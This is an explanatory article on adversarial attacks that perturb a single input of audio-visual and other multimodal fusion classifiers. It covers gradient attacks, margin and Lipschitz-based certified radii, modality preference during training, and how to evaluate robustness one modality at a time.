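# Attacks on a single input of a multimodal model, and margin-based regularisation as a defence

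## Fusion models, adversarial perturbations and margins

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in several kinds of data, or modalities, such as video, sound, depth readings or text. Fusion is the step at which the model combines what it has extracted from each modality. Multimodal models recognise actions and emotions, transcribe speech with the help of lip movements, and find cars using a camera and a laser scanner. A single-modality attack is a worst-case perturbation of one modality, such as the sound, that leaves the others unchanged. The unchanged modalities often fail to keep the prediction correct. Margin-based regularisation is a training method that tries to fix this by strengthening the modalities a model has neglected.

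### A classifier that uses video and sound

A multimodal classifier can name the action in a short clip from its frames and soundtrack. Researchers often train such models on Kinetics-Sounds. In *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) describe this dataset as about 19,000 ten-second YouTube clips of 31 human actions. The dataset's makers picked actions that a person could in principle both see and hear, such as playing an instrument.

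Each modality first passes through its own encoder, a neural network that turns the raw input into a list of numbers called features. For sound, the raw input is usually a spectrogram, a picture of the recording's energy at each frequency and moment. Nagrani, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attention Bottlenecks for Multimodal Fusion* that this lets engineers reuse networks designed for images.

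The last layer turns the features into one raw score, called a logit, for each of the 31 classes. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

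A very common design lays the two feature lists end to end and applies a single linear layer to the result. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, write its logits in two equivalent ways:

h(x) = W [φ_v(x_v) ; φ_a(x_a)] + b = W_v φ_v(x_v) + W_a φ_a(x_a) + b

Here x_v and x_a are the video and the sound, φ_v and φ_a are their encoders, W is a matrix of weights, and b contains a bias for each class. The second form holds because each column of W multiplies one feature. The columns that multiply video features make up W_v, and the rest make up W_a. So each class score is a video score plus a sound score plus a constant. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the same sum for any number of modalities.

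Some invented numbers for a clip of someone playing the guitar, with the biases at zero:

| Class | Score from video | Score from sound | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing guitar | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Playing violin | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Guitar wins comfortably, mostly because of the sound. However, the sum includes no check that the two modalities agree. If someone alters the soundtrack so that its violin score rises from 1.0 to 5.0, violin wins by 6.5 to 6.0, even though the video still favours guitar.

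### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion models differ in how much they process each modality separately before combining them. Nagrani and colleagues define the options for a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar layers. In early fusion, video and sound interact from the first layer. In late fusion, they stay separate through the whole stack and the model only averages their logits. Anything in between is mid or intermediate fusion. One reason to delay fusion is that low-level visual features, such as edges and corners, may have no counterpart in the sound.

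Papers label fusion models inconsistently. Wei and colleagues call the concatenate-then-linear model "late fusion". *Multimodal Machine Learning* (Baltrušaitis, Ahuja and Morency, 2017), a survey, uses "early fusion" for joining features right after extraction and "late fusion" for combining finished decisions by averaging or voting. The concatenate-then-linear model would count as intermediate fusion under the definitions in *MultiMed* (2024), a medical benchmark. It is safer to check whether the additive formula holds than to rely on the label. The formula holds exactly when only a linear layer follows the concatenation. It fails for transformers whose layers mix the modalities, because each internal feature already depends on both inputs.

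### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by an attacker to make the model wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes suffice because networks behave much like weighted sums of many inputs. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose their weights have an average magnitude of 0.01, and an attacker moves every number by 1/255 (one brightness level in an 8-bit image) in the harmful direction. The score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which is more than the 3.5 points separating guitar from violin. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less because its helpful and harmful changes mostly cancel.

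The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the perturbation δ under a stated norm. Two norms matter here:

- The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input.
- The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The perturbation in the example has an l∞ norm of about 0.004 and an l2 norm of about 1.5, so a budget is meaningless without its norm. Budgets for different modalities are also hard to compare. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) allowed 8/256 for video frames and 0.8 for sound in the same experiment, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

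### Gradient attacks

An attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(x, y), where y is the correct class. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each input number. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

In words: move every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. That uses up an l∞ budget in one step. The fast gradient method (FGM) is the version for an l2 budget, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, give as:

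x′ = x + ε · ∇ₓL(x, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₂

In words: travel a distance ε straight up the slope of the loss.

FGSM and FGM are both crude. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest successful perturbation. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls FGM weak by modern standards, though still highly effective against models without robust training. The weakness comes from curvature, because the direction that is steepest at x may no longer be a good one at a distance ε.

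Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by recomputing the gradient as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Each iteration takes a small step of size α in the direction that increases the loss, then uses the projection Π to bring the result back inside the budget. For an l2 budget, the normalised gradient replaces the sign of the gradient. Iteration makes the attack more effective. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, one step of FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images and the iterated version succeeded on all of them.

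Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing much stronger perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much stronger perturbations. This evidence comes from small image datasets and is not a proof, but it helps explain why PGD is a standard test.

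To restrict any of these attacks to a single modality, the attacker computes the gradient for that modality only and leaves the others unchanged. To attack the audio, for instance, the attacker searches for the δ within the budget that maximises L((x_v, x_a + δ), y).

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed data, and robust accuracy is accuracy on data perturbed by a stated attack within a stated budget. The two can differ greatly even in a simple model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its clean accuracy was 98.4%, but its robust accuracy against FGSM with ε = 0.25 was 1%. A high robust accuracy is weaker evidence than a low one, because the attack may have failed to find a perturbation that causes an error.

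### Margins, Lipschitz constants and certified radii

A different approach uses margins to prove that no successful perturbation exists within some distance. The fused margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the prediction is right. For the guitar clip it is 6.0 − 2.5 = 3.5.

Since the logits are sums, the margin is also a sum, with 0.5 coming from the video and 3.0 from the sound. Yang, Wei and colleagues write each modality's share as the product of an integration factor and a unimodal margin. The integration factor is the length of the difference between the modality's weight vectors for the two classes. The unimodal margin is the share divided by that length, and it measures how strongly the modality alone favours the correct class over the rival. If the length for sound were 2, sound would have a unimodal margin of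 1.5, which would enter the fused margin with a weight of 2.

A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit change of the input. Suppose the margin over every rival class has a Lipschitz constant of 7 in the l2 norm. An attacker who wants to wipe out a margin of 3.5 must then move the input by at least

3.5 / 7 = 0.5

The prediction has a certified radius of 0.5, which means it is proven that no algorithm can change the prediction with a perturbation smaller than 0.5. A larger margin or a smaller Lipschitz constant would increase this radius.

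Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a general form of this for models with one input. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of logits, any perturbation shorter than the margin divided by √2 · L is harmless. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the correct logit falls by exactly as much as the rival's rises. (Yang, Wei and colleagues extend the argument to several modalities, each with its own constant.)

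The weak point is the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly is infeasible for large networks, so Tsuzuku and colleagues bound each layer separately and combine the bounds, mainly by multiplying them. The result is valid but pessimistic, because an input rarely triggers the worst case of every layer at once. For a network with ordinary training, they estimated that their computed constant was about 40 times too large. When they multiplied all the gaps they had estimated, the certified radius came out about 80 times smaller than the smallest perturbation that an actual attack needed. Special training narrows this gap. Even so, the certified radius is only a lower limit on the perturbation needed to change the prediction, and the true minimum lies somewhere between that radius and the size of the smallest successful attack.

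### The expectation that spare inputs protect a model

Baltrušaitis and colleagues list more robust predictions first among the benefits of fusion. The intuition is that separate sensors rarely fail at the same moment, so if they carry some of the same information, one can compensate for another. For example, a camera works poorly at night, but a laser scanner works normally. In information-theoretic terms, a set of inputs never contains less information about the answer than any one of them does.

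But the model does not necessarily make good use of the information in its inputs. A missing input also differs from an attacked one. In the additive model, a silent soundtrack mostly just fails to add evidence for guitar, whereas an attacked soundtrack adds evidence for violin that the video has to outweigh.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, were early to question the expectation, with a very small example. Suppose a target depends on one quantity that only the camera measures, one that only the laser scanner measures, and one that both measure. If the shared quantity has a true weight of 10, a linear model can give weights of 5 and 5 to the camera and scanner measurements of it, or weights of 1 and 9. Every split that adds up to 10 is perfect on clean data, so the splits can't be distinguished by clean accuracy. With the 1-and-9 split, however,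 an error of 0.1 in the shared quantity shifts the output by 0.1 if it enters through the camera and by 0.9 if it enters through the scanner.

This proves that a lopsided model is possible, but not that training will produce one. Kim and Ghosh note that a standard least-squares fit splits the weight evenly. Experiments are needed to show whether deep networks end up lopsided. Kim and Ghosh also posed the adversarial version of the problem, which looks for the most damaging perturbation of any single source, and solved it for a simple linear classifier. Their experiments on a car detector used random noise and reduced resolution but no attacks.

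In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM and PGD against MFNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene using a colour camera and a thermal camera. They found that perturbing either camera's input alone severely degraded its performance. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran adversarial tests on audio-visual models, comparing early, middle and late fusion. Yang, Lin and colleagues later presented their work as, to their knowledge, the first empirical study of single-source attacks, which overlooks the thermal-camera result. They did go further by testing models with three modalities, where an attack on any one input could still make the model fail even though the other two were clean.

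## Why changing one input can overturn the prediction

### Adding scores is different from voting

Additive fusion sums the scores from each input, so a single score can be large enough to outweigh all the others. In a majority vote among three classifiers, by contrast, corrupting one would not change the outcome as long as the other two agreed.

Suppose video, sound and depth each contribute 1.2 to the margin of guitar over violin, for a fused margin of 3.6. An attacker who pushes the sound's contribution below −2.4 changes the prediction to violin, even though the clean video and depth inputs still favour guitar. With ten inputs that contribute 0.36 each, the fused margin is again 3.6, so the attacker still has to lower one contribution by more than 3.6. An extra clean input helps only by the amount it adds to the fused margin.

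In a real model each contribution has some limit, since a pixel can't be darker than black, but the linear layer doesn't keep that limit small. A model could cap contributions more tightly, and behave more like a vote, by giving each modality its own softmax and averaging the resulting probabilities. If three modalities each gave guitar a lead of 0.9 over violin, an attacker who changed one input could at worst turn its lead into −1. The average lead would still be (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) / 3, or about 0.27. With only two modalities it would be −0.05, and the model would predict violin despite the cap.

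### From a margin to a guaranteed distance

A Lipschitz constant converts this push of 3.6 in the score into a minimum change in the input. Yang, Wei and colleagues worked this out for models with separate encoders and a single linear layer on top. They compare the correct class y with one rival class j at a time. For the sound, the integration factor and the unimodal margin are:

c_a = ‖W_a,y − W_a,j‖₂

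ζ_a(x_a) = (W_a,y − W_a,j) · φ_a(x_a) / c_a

Here W_a,y and W_a,j are the sound weights for the two classes. Geometrically, ζ_a is the distance from the clip's sound features to the surface where sound alone scores both classes equally, with a minus sign on the wrong side of it. The video has its own c_v and ζ_v. If β is the difference between the two classes' biases, the fused margin is:

M(x) = c_a ζ_a(x_a) + c_v ζ_v(x_v) + β

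The last ingredient is a Lipschitz constant for each unimodal margin. Changing the sound by a distance d_a changes ζ_a by at most τ_a d_a, and changing the video by d_v changes ζ_v by at most τ_v d_v. The bound then takes four steps:

1. Let x′ be a perturbed clip that sits exactly on the boundary between the two classes, so M(x′) = 0. Then M(x) equals M(x) − M(x′). The biases cancel in this difference, which leaves c_a times the drop in ζ_a plus c_v times the drop in ζ_v.
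2. The Lipschitz constants limit both drops, so M(x) ≤ c_a τ_a d_a + c_v τ_v d_v.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most √((c_a τ_a)² + (c_v τ_v)²) × √(d_a² + d_v²). The second factor is the l2 norm of the whole perturbation.
4. Dividing by the first factor gives a minimum size for any perturbation that reaches the boundary.

The result is Theorem 3.3 of the paper, which covers attacks on both inputs at once:

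‖x − x′‖₂ ≥ M(x) / √((c_a τ_a)² + (c_v τ_v)²)

If the attacker may change only the sound, d_v is zero and step 3 is unnecessary. That gives Proposition 3.4:

‖x_a − x_a′‖₂ ≥ M(x) / (c_a τ_a)

(The published proof also argues that the smallest successful perturbation never raises either unimodal margin. The bound doesn't need this, because a drop is never larger than its absolute value.)

The bound for an attack on the video has the same numerator, but its denominator is c_v τ_v. The two bounds therefore differ only in the product of the integration factor and the Lipschitz constant, which Yang and colleagues call the vulnerability indicator, η. The clean input appears only in the numerator, through its contribution to the fused margin. With more than two modalities, the numerator gains one term for each extra input, while the denominator for a single-modality attack does not change.

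Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, derived the same bound for late fusion, where the model takes a weighted average of each modality's logits. The averaging weights replace the integration factors, so averaging logits is no more like a vote than adding them is. Their proof uses the same weights before and after the perturbation, so it does not account for attacks that change the weights as well as the logits, which are possible when a model recomputes the weights for every input.

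The values of c and ζ are informative mainly in combination, because each depends on how the features are scaled. If someone multiplies every sound feature by 10 and divides the sound weights by 10, the model makes the same predictions, but c_a falls to a tenth of its value and ζ_a and τ_a grow tenfold. Only the products c_a ζ_a and c_a τ_a stay the same. For a similar reason, larger margins don't guarantee a safer model. If all the features and biases grow tenfold while the weights stay fixed, the fused margin grows tenfold, but so do the vulnerability indicators, and the guaranteed distances stay the same. Gong and colleagues' corollary that larger unimodal margins lead to greater robustness therefore holds only if the Lipschitz constants don't grow in proportion. This condition matters for any training method that works by enlarging margins.

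### A worked example

Take the guitar clip again, with the video's contribution raised slightly to 0.6 and the biases at zero. The Lipschitz constants are invented.

| | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Integration factor c | 2 | 1 |
| Unimodal margin ζ | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Lipschitz constant τ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to the fused margin, c × ζ | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Vulnerability indicator, c × τ | 6 | 0.5 |
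| Guaranteed radius | 3.6 / 6 = 0.6 | 3.6 / 0.5 = 7.2 |

The guarantee is twelve times weaker for the sound than for the video. For an attack on both inputs, the denominator is √(6² + 0.5²), or about 6.02, and the radius is 0.598, almost the same as for sound alone. In general, the joint radius r satisfies 1/r² = 1/r_a² + 1/r_v², where r_a and r_v are the two single-modality radii. The smaller radius contributes the larger term to this sum, so making the other input very stable barely increases the joint radius.

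How much does the clean video protect the clip when someone attacks the sound? The radius for the sound splits into two parts:

r_a = ζ_a / τ_a + c_v ζ_v / (c_a τ_a) = 0.5 + 0.1

The first part is the radius that the sound half of the model would have without the video. The clean video adds 0.1 to that radius. It would add 0.25 if its unimodal margin were 1.5, as large as the sound's. To double the radius that sound has alone, the video would have to contribute 3.0 to the fused margin, as much as the sound does.

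Halving the sound's Lipschitz constant doubles the radius to 1.2. Halving the sound's integration factor instead lowers the fused margin from 3.6 to 2.1, but also lowers the indicator from 6 to 3, so the radius rises to 0.7. A prediction can therefore become less confident and still have a better guarantee. CRMT, the training method examined later, first enlarges small unimodal margins and then adjusts the weights given to each modality.

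### What the vulnerability indicator explains

Yang and colleagues use the indicator to explain why attacks on one modality work better than attacks on another. But the radii are only lower limits, so a smaller radius doesn't strictly prove that an attack can succeed with a smaller change to the input.

The inference holds for linear classifiers. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, showed that a bound of this kind is exact for them, meaning that some perturbation of exactly the guaranteed size reaches the boundary. In the linear fusion model of Kim and Ghosh, for example, an attack that moves every number in one source by ε lowers the correct score by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights on that source. In the earlier example of the camera and the laser scanner, suppose the quantity that each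 measures alone has a weight of 1. Under the 1-and-9 split, an attack on the camera lowers the score by 2ε and an attack on the scanner lowers it by 10ε. Under the even split, either attack lowers it by 6ε. The indicator plays the same role here, although the norm is different.

For deep encoders, the explanation needs support from measurements. Yang and colleagues calculated indicators for pairs of classes in a model trained with ordinary joint training on Kinetics-Sounds, and separately counted the clips that withstood perturbations of each size. Sound was the more vulnerable input by both measures. This agreement is good evidence for this model, but it doesn't show that the indicator would rank the inputs correctly in every other model.

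The indicator also depends on units, because a Lipschitz constant measures the change in the margin per unit of input. Rescaling the spectrogram therefore changes the sound's indicator. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by multiplying the length of the loss gradient with respect to a modality's features by the length of those features. The product estimates how much the loss would rise if an attacker changed each modality's features by the same percentage. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, and because it doesn't require additive scores, it also works for models that mix their inputs. However, it relies on the slope at a single point, so it can rank modalities but can't certify a radius.

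### When the clean input points the wrong way

The clean video helped in the example because it favoured guitar. If it had favoured violin, its contribution would have been negative, and the fused model would have had a smaller guaranteed radius than its sound half alone. Fusion can therefore make a particular clip easier to attack.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) address this situation in Theorem 1 of *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-Scale Audio Visual Learning*. They state that, for some sample, an attacker can change the fused prediction by perturbing one modality by no more than that modality would have withstood by itself. The proof uses a two-class model, where a negative total means the correct class, and a sample on which sound is right and video is wrong.

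For example, let sound score −3 and video +1, for a correct total of −2. Sound alone would give the right answer until an attacker raised its score by 3. But the score changes continuously as the perturbation grows, so on its way to zero it must pass through −0.5. At that point the total is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which is wrong. The attacker has broken the fused model with a perturbation that sound alone would have survived. (If video is wrong by more than sound is right, the fused prediction is already wrong, and the proof counts this as a success with no perturbation at all.)

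The theorem shows that extra inputs do not always improve robustness, but not how often they fail to. Its proof starts from a sample on which the modalities disagree, and one such sample is enough to make the theorem true. When the modalities agree, the same arithmetic makes fusion more robust. If the video had scored −1, the total would have been −4, and the attacker would have needed to raise the sound's score by 4 instead of the 3 needed with sound alone.

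Li and colleagues compare the fused model only with its own sound half, using the same encoder and weights. A separately trained sound classifier would have a different encoder, which could be more sensitive or less. Whether fusion improves robustness on average has to be tested by experiment. Li and colleagues also ran attacks, and these, rather than the theorem, are the evidence that single-modality failures are common in some models.

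### A certificate has to cover every rival class

The calculation so far covers only one wrong answer, violin. A certificate has to rule out every wrong answer, and the one with the closest score may not be the one that takes the smallest change to the input to produce.

Suppose mandolin is a third class, and guitar's score is 4.2 higher than mandolin's. The sound contributes 3.6 of this with an integration factor of 3, and its Lipschitz constant is again 3. The indicator is then 9, and the radius is 4.2 / 9, or 0.47. Violin scores higher than mandolin on the clean clip, but the guarantee against mandolin covers a smaller change to the sound, so the certified radius for the sound is 0.47 instead of 0.6.

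Yang and colleagues state their bounds for the "closest" class. The inequality is correct for whichever class the perturbed clip ends up tied with, but that class isn't known in advance, and using the runner-up from the clean clip can give a bound that is too large. Hein and Andriushchenko take the minimum over all other classes, and Tsuzuku and colleagues require their condition for a linear last layer to hold for every other class. Taking this minimum also turns the two-modality bounds into proper certificates.

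The Lipschitz constants also have to be upper limits throughout the region that the certificate covers. A constant that holds only near the clip is often much smaller than a global one, up to eight times smaller in Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments. But if τ_a = 3 holds only within 0.4 of the clip, the certificate can't extend beyond 0.4, even if the division gives a larger radius.

A simpler approach is to use one constant for all classes, so that only the margin over the runner-up matters. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), sets out this condition for models with one input. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SAGG*, apply the idea to several inputs. SAGG itself is a training method that discards samples with a corrupted modality. The paper's radius for an attack on the sound alone is:

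r_a = M(x) / (2 L_a)

Here M(x) is the margin over the strongest rival, and L_a is the encoder's Lipschitz constant times the operator norm of the sound weights (the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch any vector). No class score can therefore change by more than L_a per unit of perturbation. The factor of 2 is needed because the correct score could fall and a rival's score could rise, both by the full amount.

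This radius is valid against every rival, but it is always smaller than the radius from the corrected Proposition 3.4. The difference between two rows of a matrix can't be longer than √2 times the matrix's operator norm, and the unimodal margin can't change faster than the features do. Therefore c_a τ_a is at most √2 · L_a, and the SAGG radius is at most 1/√2, or about 71%, of the corrected one. For the guitar clip with violin as the only rival, it would be at most 0.42, compared with 0.6. Zhang and Zhang could remove this part of the gap by replacing the 2 with √2, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do for a single input. Any further gap comes from using one matrix norm for all pairs of classes.

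Zhang and Zhang also calculated radii for models trained on Kinetics-Sounds, for equal-sized perturbations of both inputs. The mean radius was 0.073 for plain concatenation and 0.185 with SAGG. These radii are useful for comparing models but are not certificates, because the encoder constants are estimated from the encoders' derivatives, and the estimates may miss a steeper slope. Tsuzuku and colleagues rule out using approximated constants for certification.

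### Fusion that mixes the inputs earlier

In the additive model, changing the sound can't affect the video's unimodal margin. In a model with intermediate fusion it can, because the video features already contain information from the sound. Yang and colleagues extend their bound to this case by giving each margin two Lipschitz constants, one for each input. For example, τ_va limits how fast the video's margin changes when the sound changes. The denominator for an attack on the sound becomes:

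c_a τ_aa + c_v τ_va

For an attack on the video, the denominator is c_v τ_vv + c_a τ_av. The first term is the old indicator, and the second is a cross term.

Suppose the guitar model has τ_va = 0.8 and τ_av = 1, with everything else unchanged. The sound's denominator rises from 6 to 6.8, so its radius falls from 0.6 to 0.53. The video's denominator rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so its radius falls from 7.2 to 1.44. The video was safe before because its integration factor was small. Mixing lets an attacker use the video to change the heavily weighted sound features, so even a modest cross term matters.

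Earlier mixing isn't necessarily worse, because a mixing layer might detect that the sound contradicts the video and reduce its influence, which would lower τ_aa. The formula adds the worst case for each route, so it can't account for routes that cancel out. When Yang and colleagues tested a transformer whose layers mix the modalities, they used only the first step of their training method, because the mixing broke the assumption behind the second.

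### How training produces a lopsided model

The bounds do not require one modality to have a much larger indicator than the others. Yang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to modality preference, the tendency of a trained model to rely on one modality and leave the others under-trained.

Changing one input can overturn the prediction partly because the modalities share a loss. Zhang and Zhang point out that the gradient reaching each encoder contains a factor that depends on the fused prediction. With cross-entropy, this factor shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. At the start of training on two classes, that probability is about 0.5 and the error is 0.5. Once the sound alone gives the correct class a logit lead of 3.0, the probability is 0.95 and the error is 0.05. The video encoder then gets a training signal about a tenth as strong, even if its features are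 still useless. The video's unimodal margin stays small because the model already classifies the clip correctly without it.

The weights in the last layer also develop unevenly across modalities. Each training step changes them in proportion to the error times the features. These changes add up when a modality's features consistently point in the same direction for a class, but largely cancel when the features are still disorganised. The modality that becomes informative first therefore tends to get larger weights and, if the features are of similar size, a larger integration factor.

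Researchers describe this process in several ways. *MOSAIC* (2026) distinguishes greedy learning, in which a network fits the easiest modality first, from competition between modalities during joint training. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) cites a proof that joint training learns only a subset of the modalities. Theoretical work discussed in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes an early phase of learning from one modality that leaves a lasting bias. These results concern particular models and assumptions, but experiments show the same pattern. In *AIM* (2025), the audio part of an audio-visual model reached similar accuracy after joint training as after training alone, but the visual part became substantially less accurate.

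An input's vulnerability depends on its integration factor times its Lipschitz constant, so the input the model prefers is not always the most vulnerable. If the Lipschitz constants in the guitar example were swapped, the sound would have an indicator of 2 × 0.5 = 1 and a radius of 3.6, while the video would have an indicator of 3 and a radius of 1.2. The model would still rely mainly on sound, but the video would be its most vulnerable input, and its smallest radius would be twice as large as before.

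Ordinary training does not encourage this better arrangement, because the loss on clean data rewards a modality for separating the classes but does not penalise features that change sharply under a small perturbation. The model can come to favour a sound encoder that picks up a faint but reliable cue because the cue works so well on clean clips. An attacker can then change the cue with a small perturbation, and the neglected video contributes little to the margin that the attacker has to overcome.

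Two studies of Kinetics-Sounds suggest that a model's preference for one input contributes to that input's vulnerability, because they found opposite preferences and the preferred input was the more vulnerable one in both. The models of Yang and colleagues preferred sound. The model of Li and colleagues relied almost entirely on video, and attacks on the sound had little effect. The preference can't be a fixed property of the dataset, since it differed between the two groups, which used different encoders and ways of sampling frames. The pattern was weaker on AudioSet, a much larger collection of labelled sound events, where Li and colleagues expected sound to dominate but found sound and video about equally robust.

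## How to test a model one input at a time

Models trained on the same dataset can be weak on opposite inputs, as in the two studies of Kinetics-Sounds, so a tester has to attack each input in turn. The test has four steps: decide who can alter which input, set an attack budget for each modality, attack each modality while the others stay clean, and report the result for each modality and the worst case. Most of the work is choosing meaningful budgets and making sure the attacks are strong enough.

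### Who can alter which input

A threat model sets out an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model and its defence except easily replaced secrets, such as fresh random numbers. Testers should count every wrong answer as a successful attack, because resisting all errors is harder than resisting one error chosen by the attacker.

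The attacker's capabilities need more thought in a multimodal model, because two modalities may come from the same sensor. Yang, Lin and colleagues tested an action recogniser that takes frames, sound and optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. They attacked the frames and left the flow clean. This fits an attacker who edits the frames after software has computed the flow from them. Someone who tampered with the camera would change both, so to model that attack, a tester would recompute the flow from the perturbed frames and treat the two modalities as one.

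### The single-source objective

Yang, Lin and colleagues define the worst perturbation of modality i as:

δ_i = arg max L(f(x_i + δ, x_−i), y), subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Here x_i is the attacked input, x_−i is all the other inputs, and p specifies the norm. This generalises the earlier attack on the audio to any modality. The best δ also depends on the clean inputs, so the attacker is assumed to see them.

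Averaging the resulting loss over the dataset gives the model's single-source performance. The gap between this and its clean performance measures how sensitive the model is to that modality. Testers usually report accuracy instead of loss. Because PGD only approximates the maximum loss, the true robust accuracy may be lower than the reported figure.

Each modality has its own robust accuracy, and averaging these can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 clips correctly. Attacking the video breaks 40 of those clips, meaning the model now misclassifies them, and attacking the sound breaks 50. The robust accuracies are therefore 50% and 40%, which average 45%. An attacker who can choose the modality for each clip reduces accuracy to 40% if every clip broken through the video can also be broken through the sound, but to zero if no clip can be broken through both.

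The separate scores can't distinguish these cases. The tester has to check each clip and count it as robust only if it survives the attack on each modality. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same per-example count for combining the results of several attacks on one input.

### Why equal budgets are not equal attacks

Yang, Lin and colleagues tested a car detector using the same l∞ budget, 16/256, for the camera image and two depth maps. How large a change this budget allows depends on how each input is scaled. It allows a change of up to 16 brightness levels in the camera image, but would allow up to 5 metres in a depth map that scaled 0–80 metres to the range 0–1.

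A perturbation budget is even harder to interpret for sound, because the meaning of a spectrogram value depends on the preprocessing. If the values are in decibels, a budget of 0.8 is close to the smallest audible difference in loudness. If they are natural logarithms of energy, it is about 3.5 decibels. If the preprocessing divides them by a standard deviation of 10 decibels, it is 8 decibels. A perturbed spectrogram also may not match any real recording, because its time windows overlap and their values have to agree.

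Text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Yang, Lin and colleagues allowed one replaced word per sentence, which changes a five-word sentence more than a thirty-word one. Replacing "good" with "bad" also changes the correct answer, so it is not a fair attack on a sentiment classifier.

The same l2 budget also allows a larger change to each number in a smaller input. Changing every number in a colour frame by one brightness level, as in the earlier example, uses an l2 budget of about 1.5, but the same change to a spectrogram with 10,000 numbers uses only 0.39.

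A tester can plot accuracy against perturbation budget, with a separate budget axis for each modality, so that budgets need not be converted between modalities. Carlini and colleagues call plots of accuracy against budget one of the most useful diagnostics. If a single number is necessary, they suggest the mean or median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

The curves are easier to compare if each axis shows a limit with a practical meaning, such as what people can perceive. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) require that listeners can hardly distinguish an attacked recording from the original. A tester could apply the same standard to video and compare accuracies at the point where people begin to notice a change. If no one is watching or listening, a physical limit makes more sense, such as the loudest sound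 the attacker can play near the microphone.

As a third option, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked the encoded features and set each modality's budget to a fixed fraction of the length of its feature list. They raised the fraction from 0 to 0.5, attacking one modality at a time, and found large differences between modalities. Like their vulnerability measure, this method doesn't depend on units, and it also works on data supplied as ready-made features. It doesn't show how hard the attack would be in practice, though, because a 10% change in the features may take a tiny change in one raw input and a large change in another.

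### How far the curve should go

For a model with one input, accuracy should eventually fall to zero as the budget grows, because an attacker with no limit can swap the image for one from another class. Carlini and colleagues use this as a check on the attack. If an unlimited attack fails on some examples, the attack is faulty.

The check that accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation grows needs changing when only one modality is under attack. A model that detects an abnormal soundtrack and relies on the video could keep much of its accuracy however much the attack changes the sound. Its accuracy curve would then level off above zero even if the attack were working correctly.

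Two other checks still work. An unlimited attack on all the modalities together should bring accuracy to zero. An unlimited attack on the sound should also do at least as much damage as replacing the soundtrack with one from another class, because the attacker could make that replacement. If replacing the soundtrack fools the model on clips where the optimised attack fails, the attack needs fixing.

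### Two reference points for reading a score

A robust accuracy of 40% is hard to interpret by itself, because attacking an input both removes useful information and adds evidence for a wrong answer. Two reference scores help separate these effects.

The first is the accuracy of the same model with the attacked modality removed. To remove sound, for example, a tester might replace it with silence, an average spectrogram or soundtracks from random clips. The choice affects the score, because a model trained without silent clips may perform poorly on silence, so it is worth trying more than one replacement and reporting which were used.

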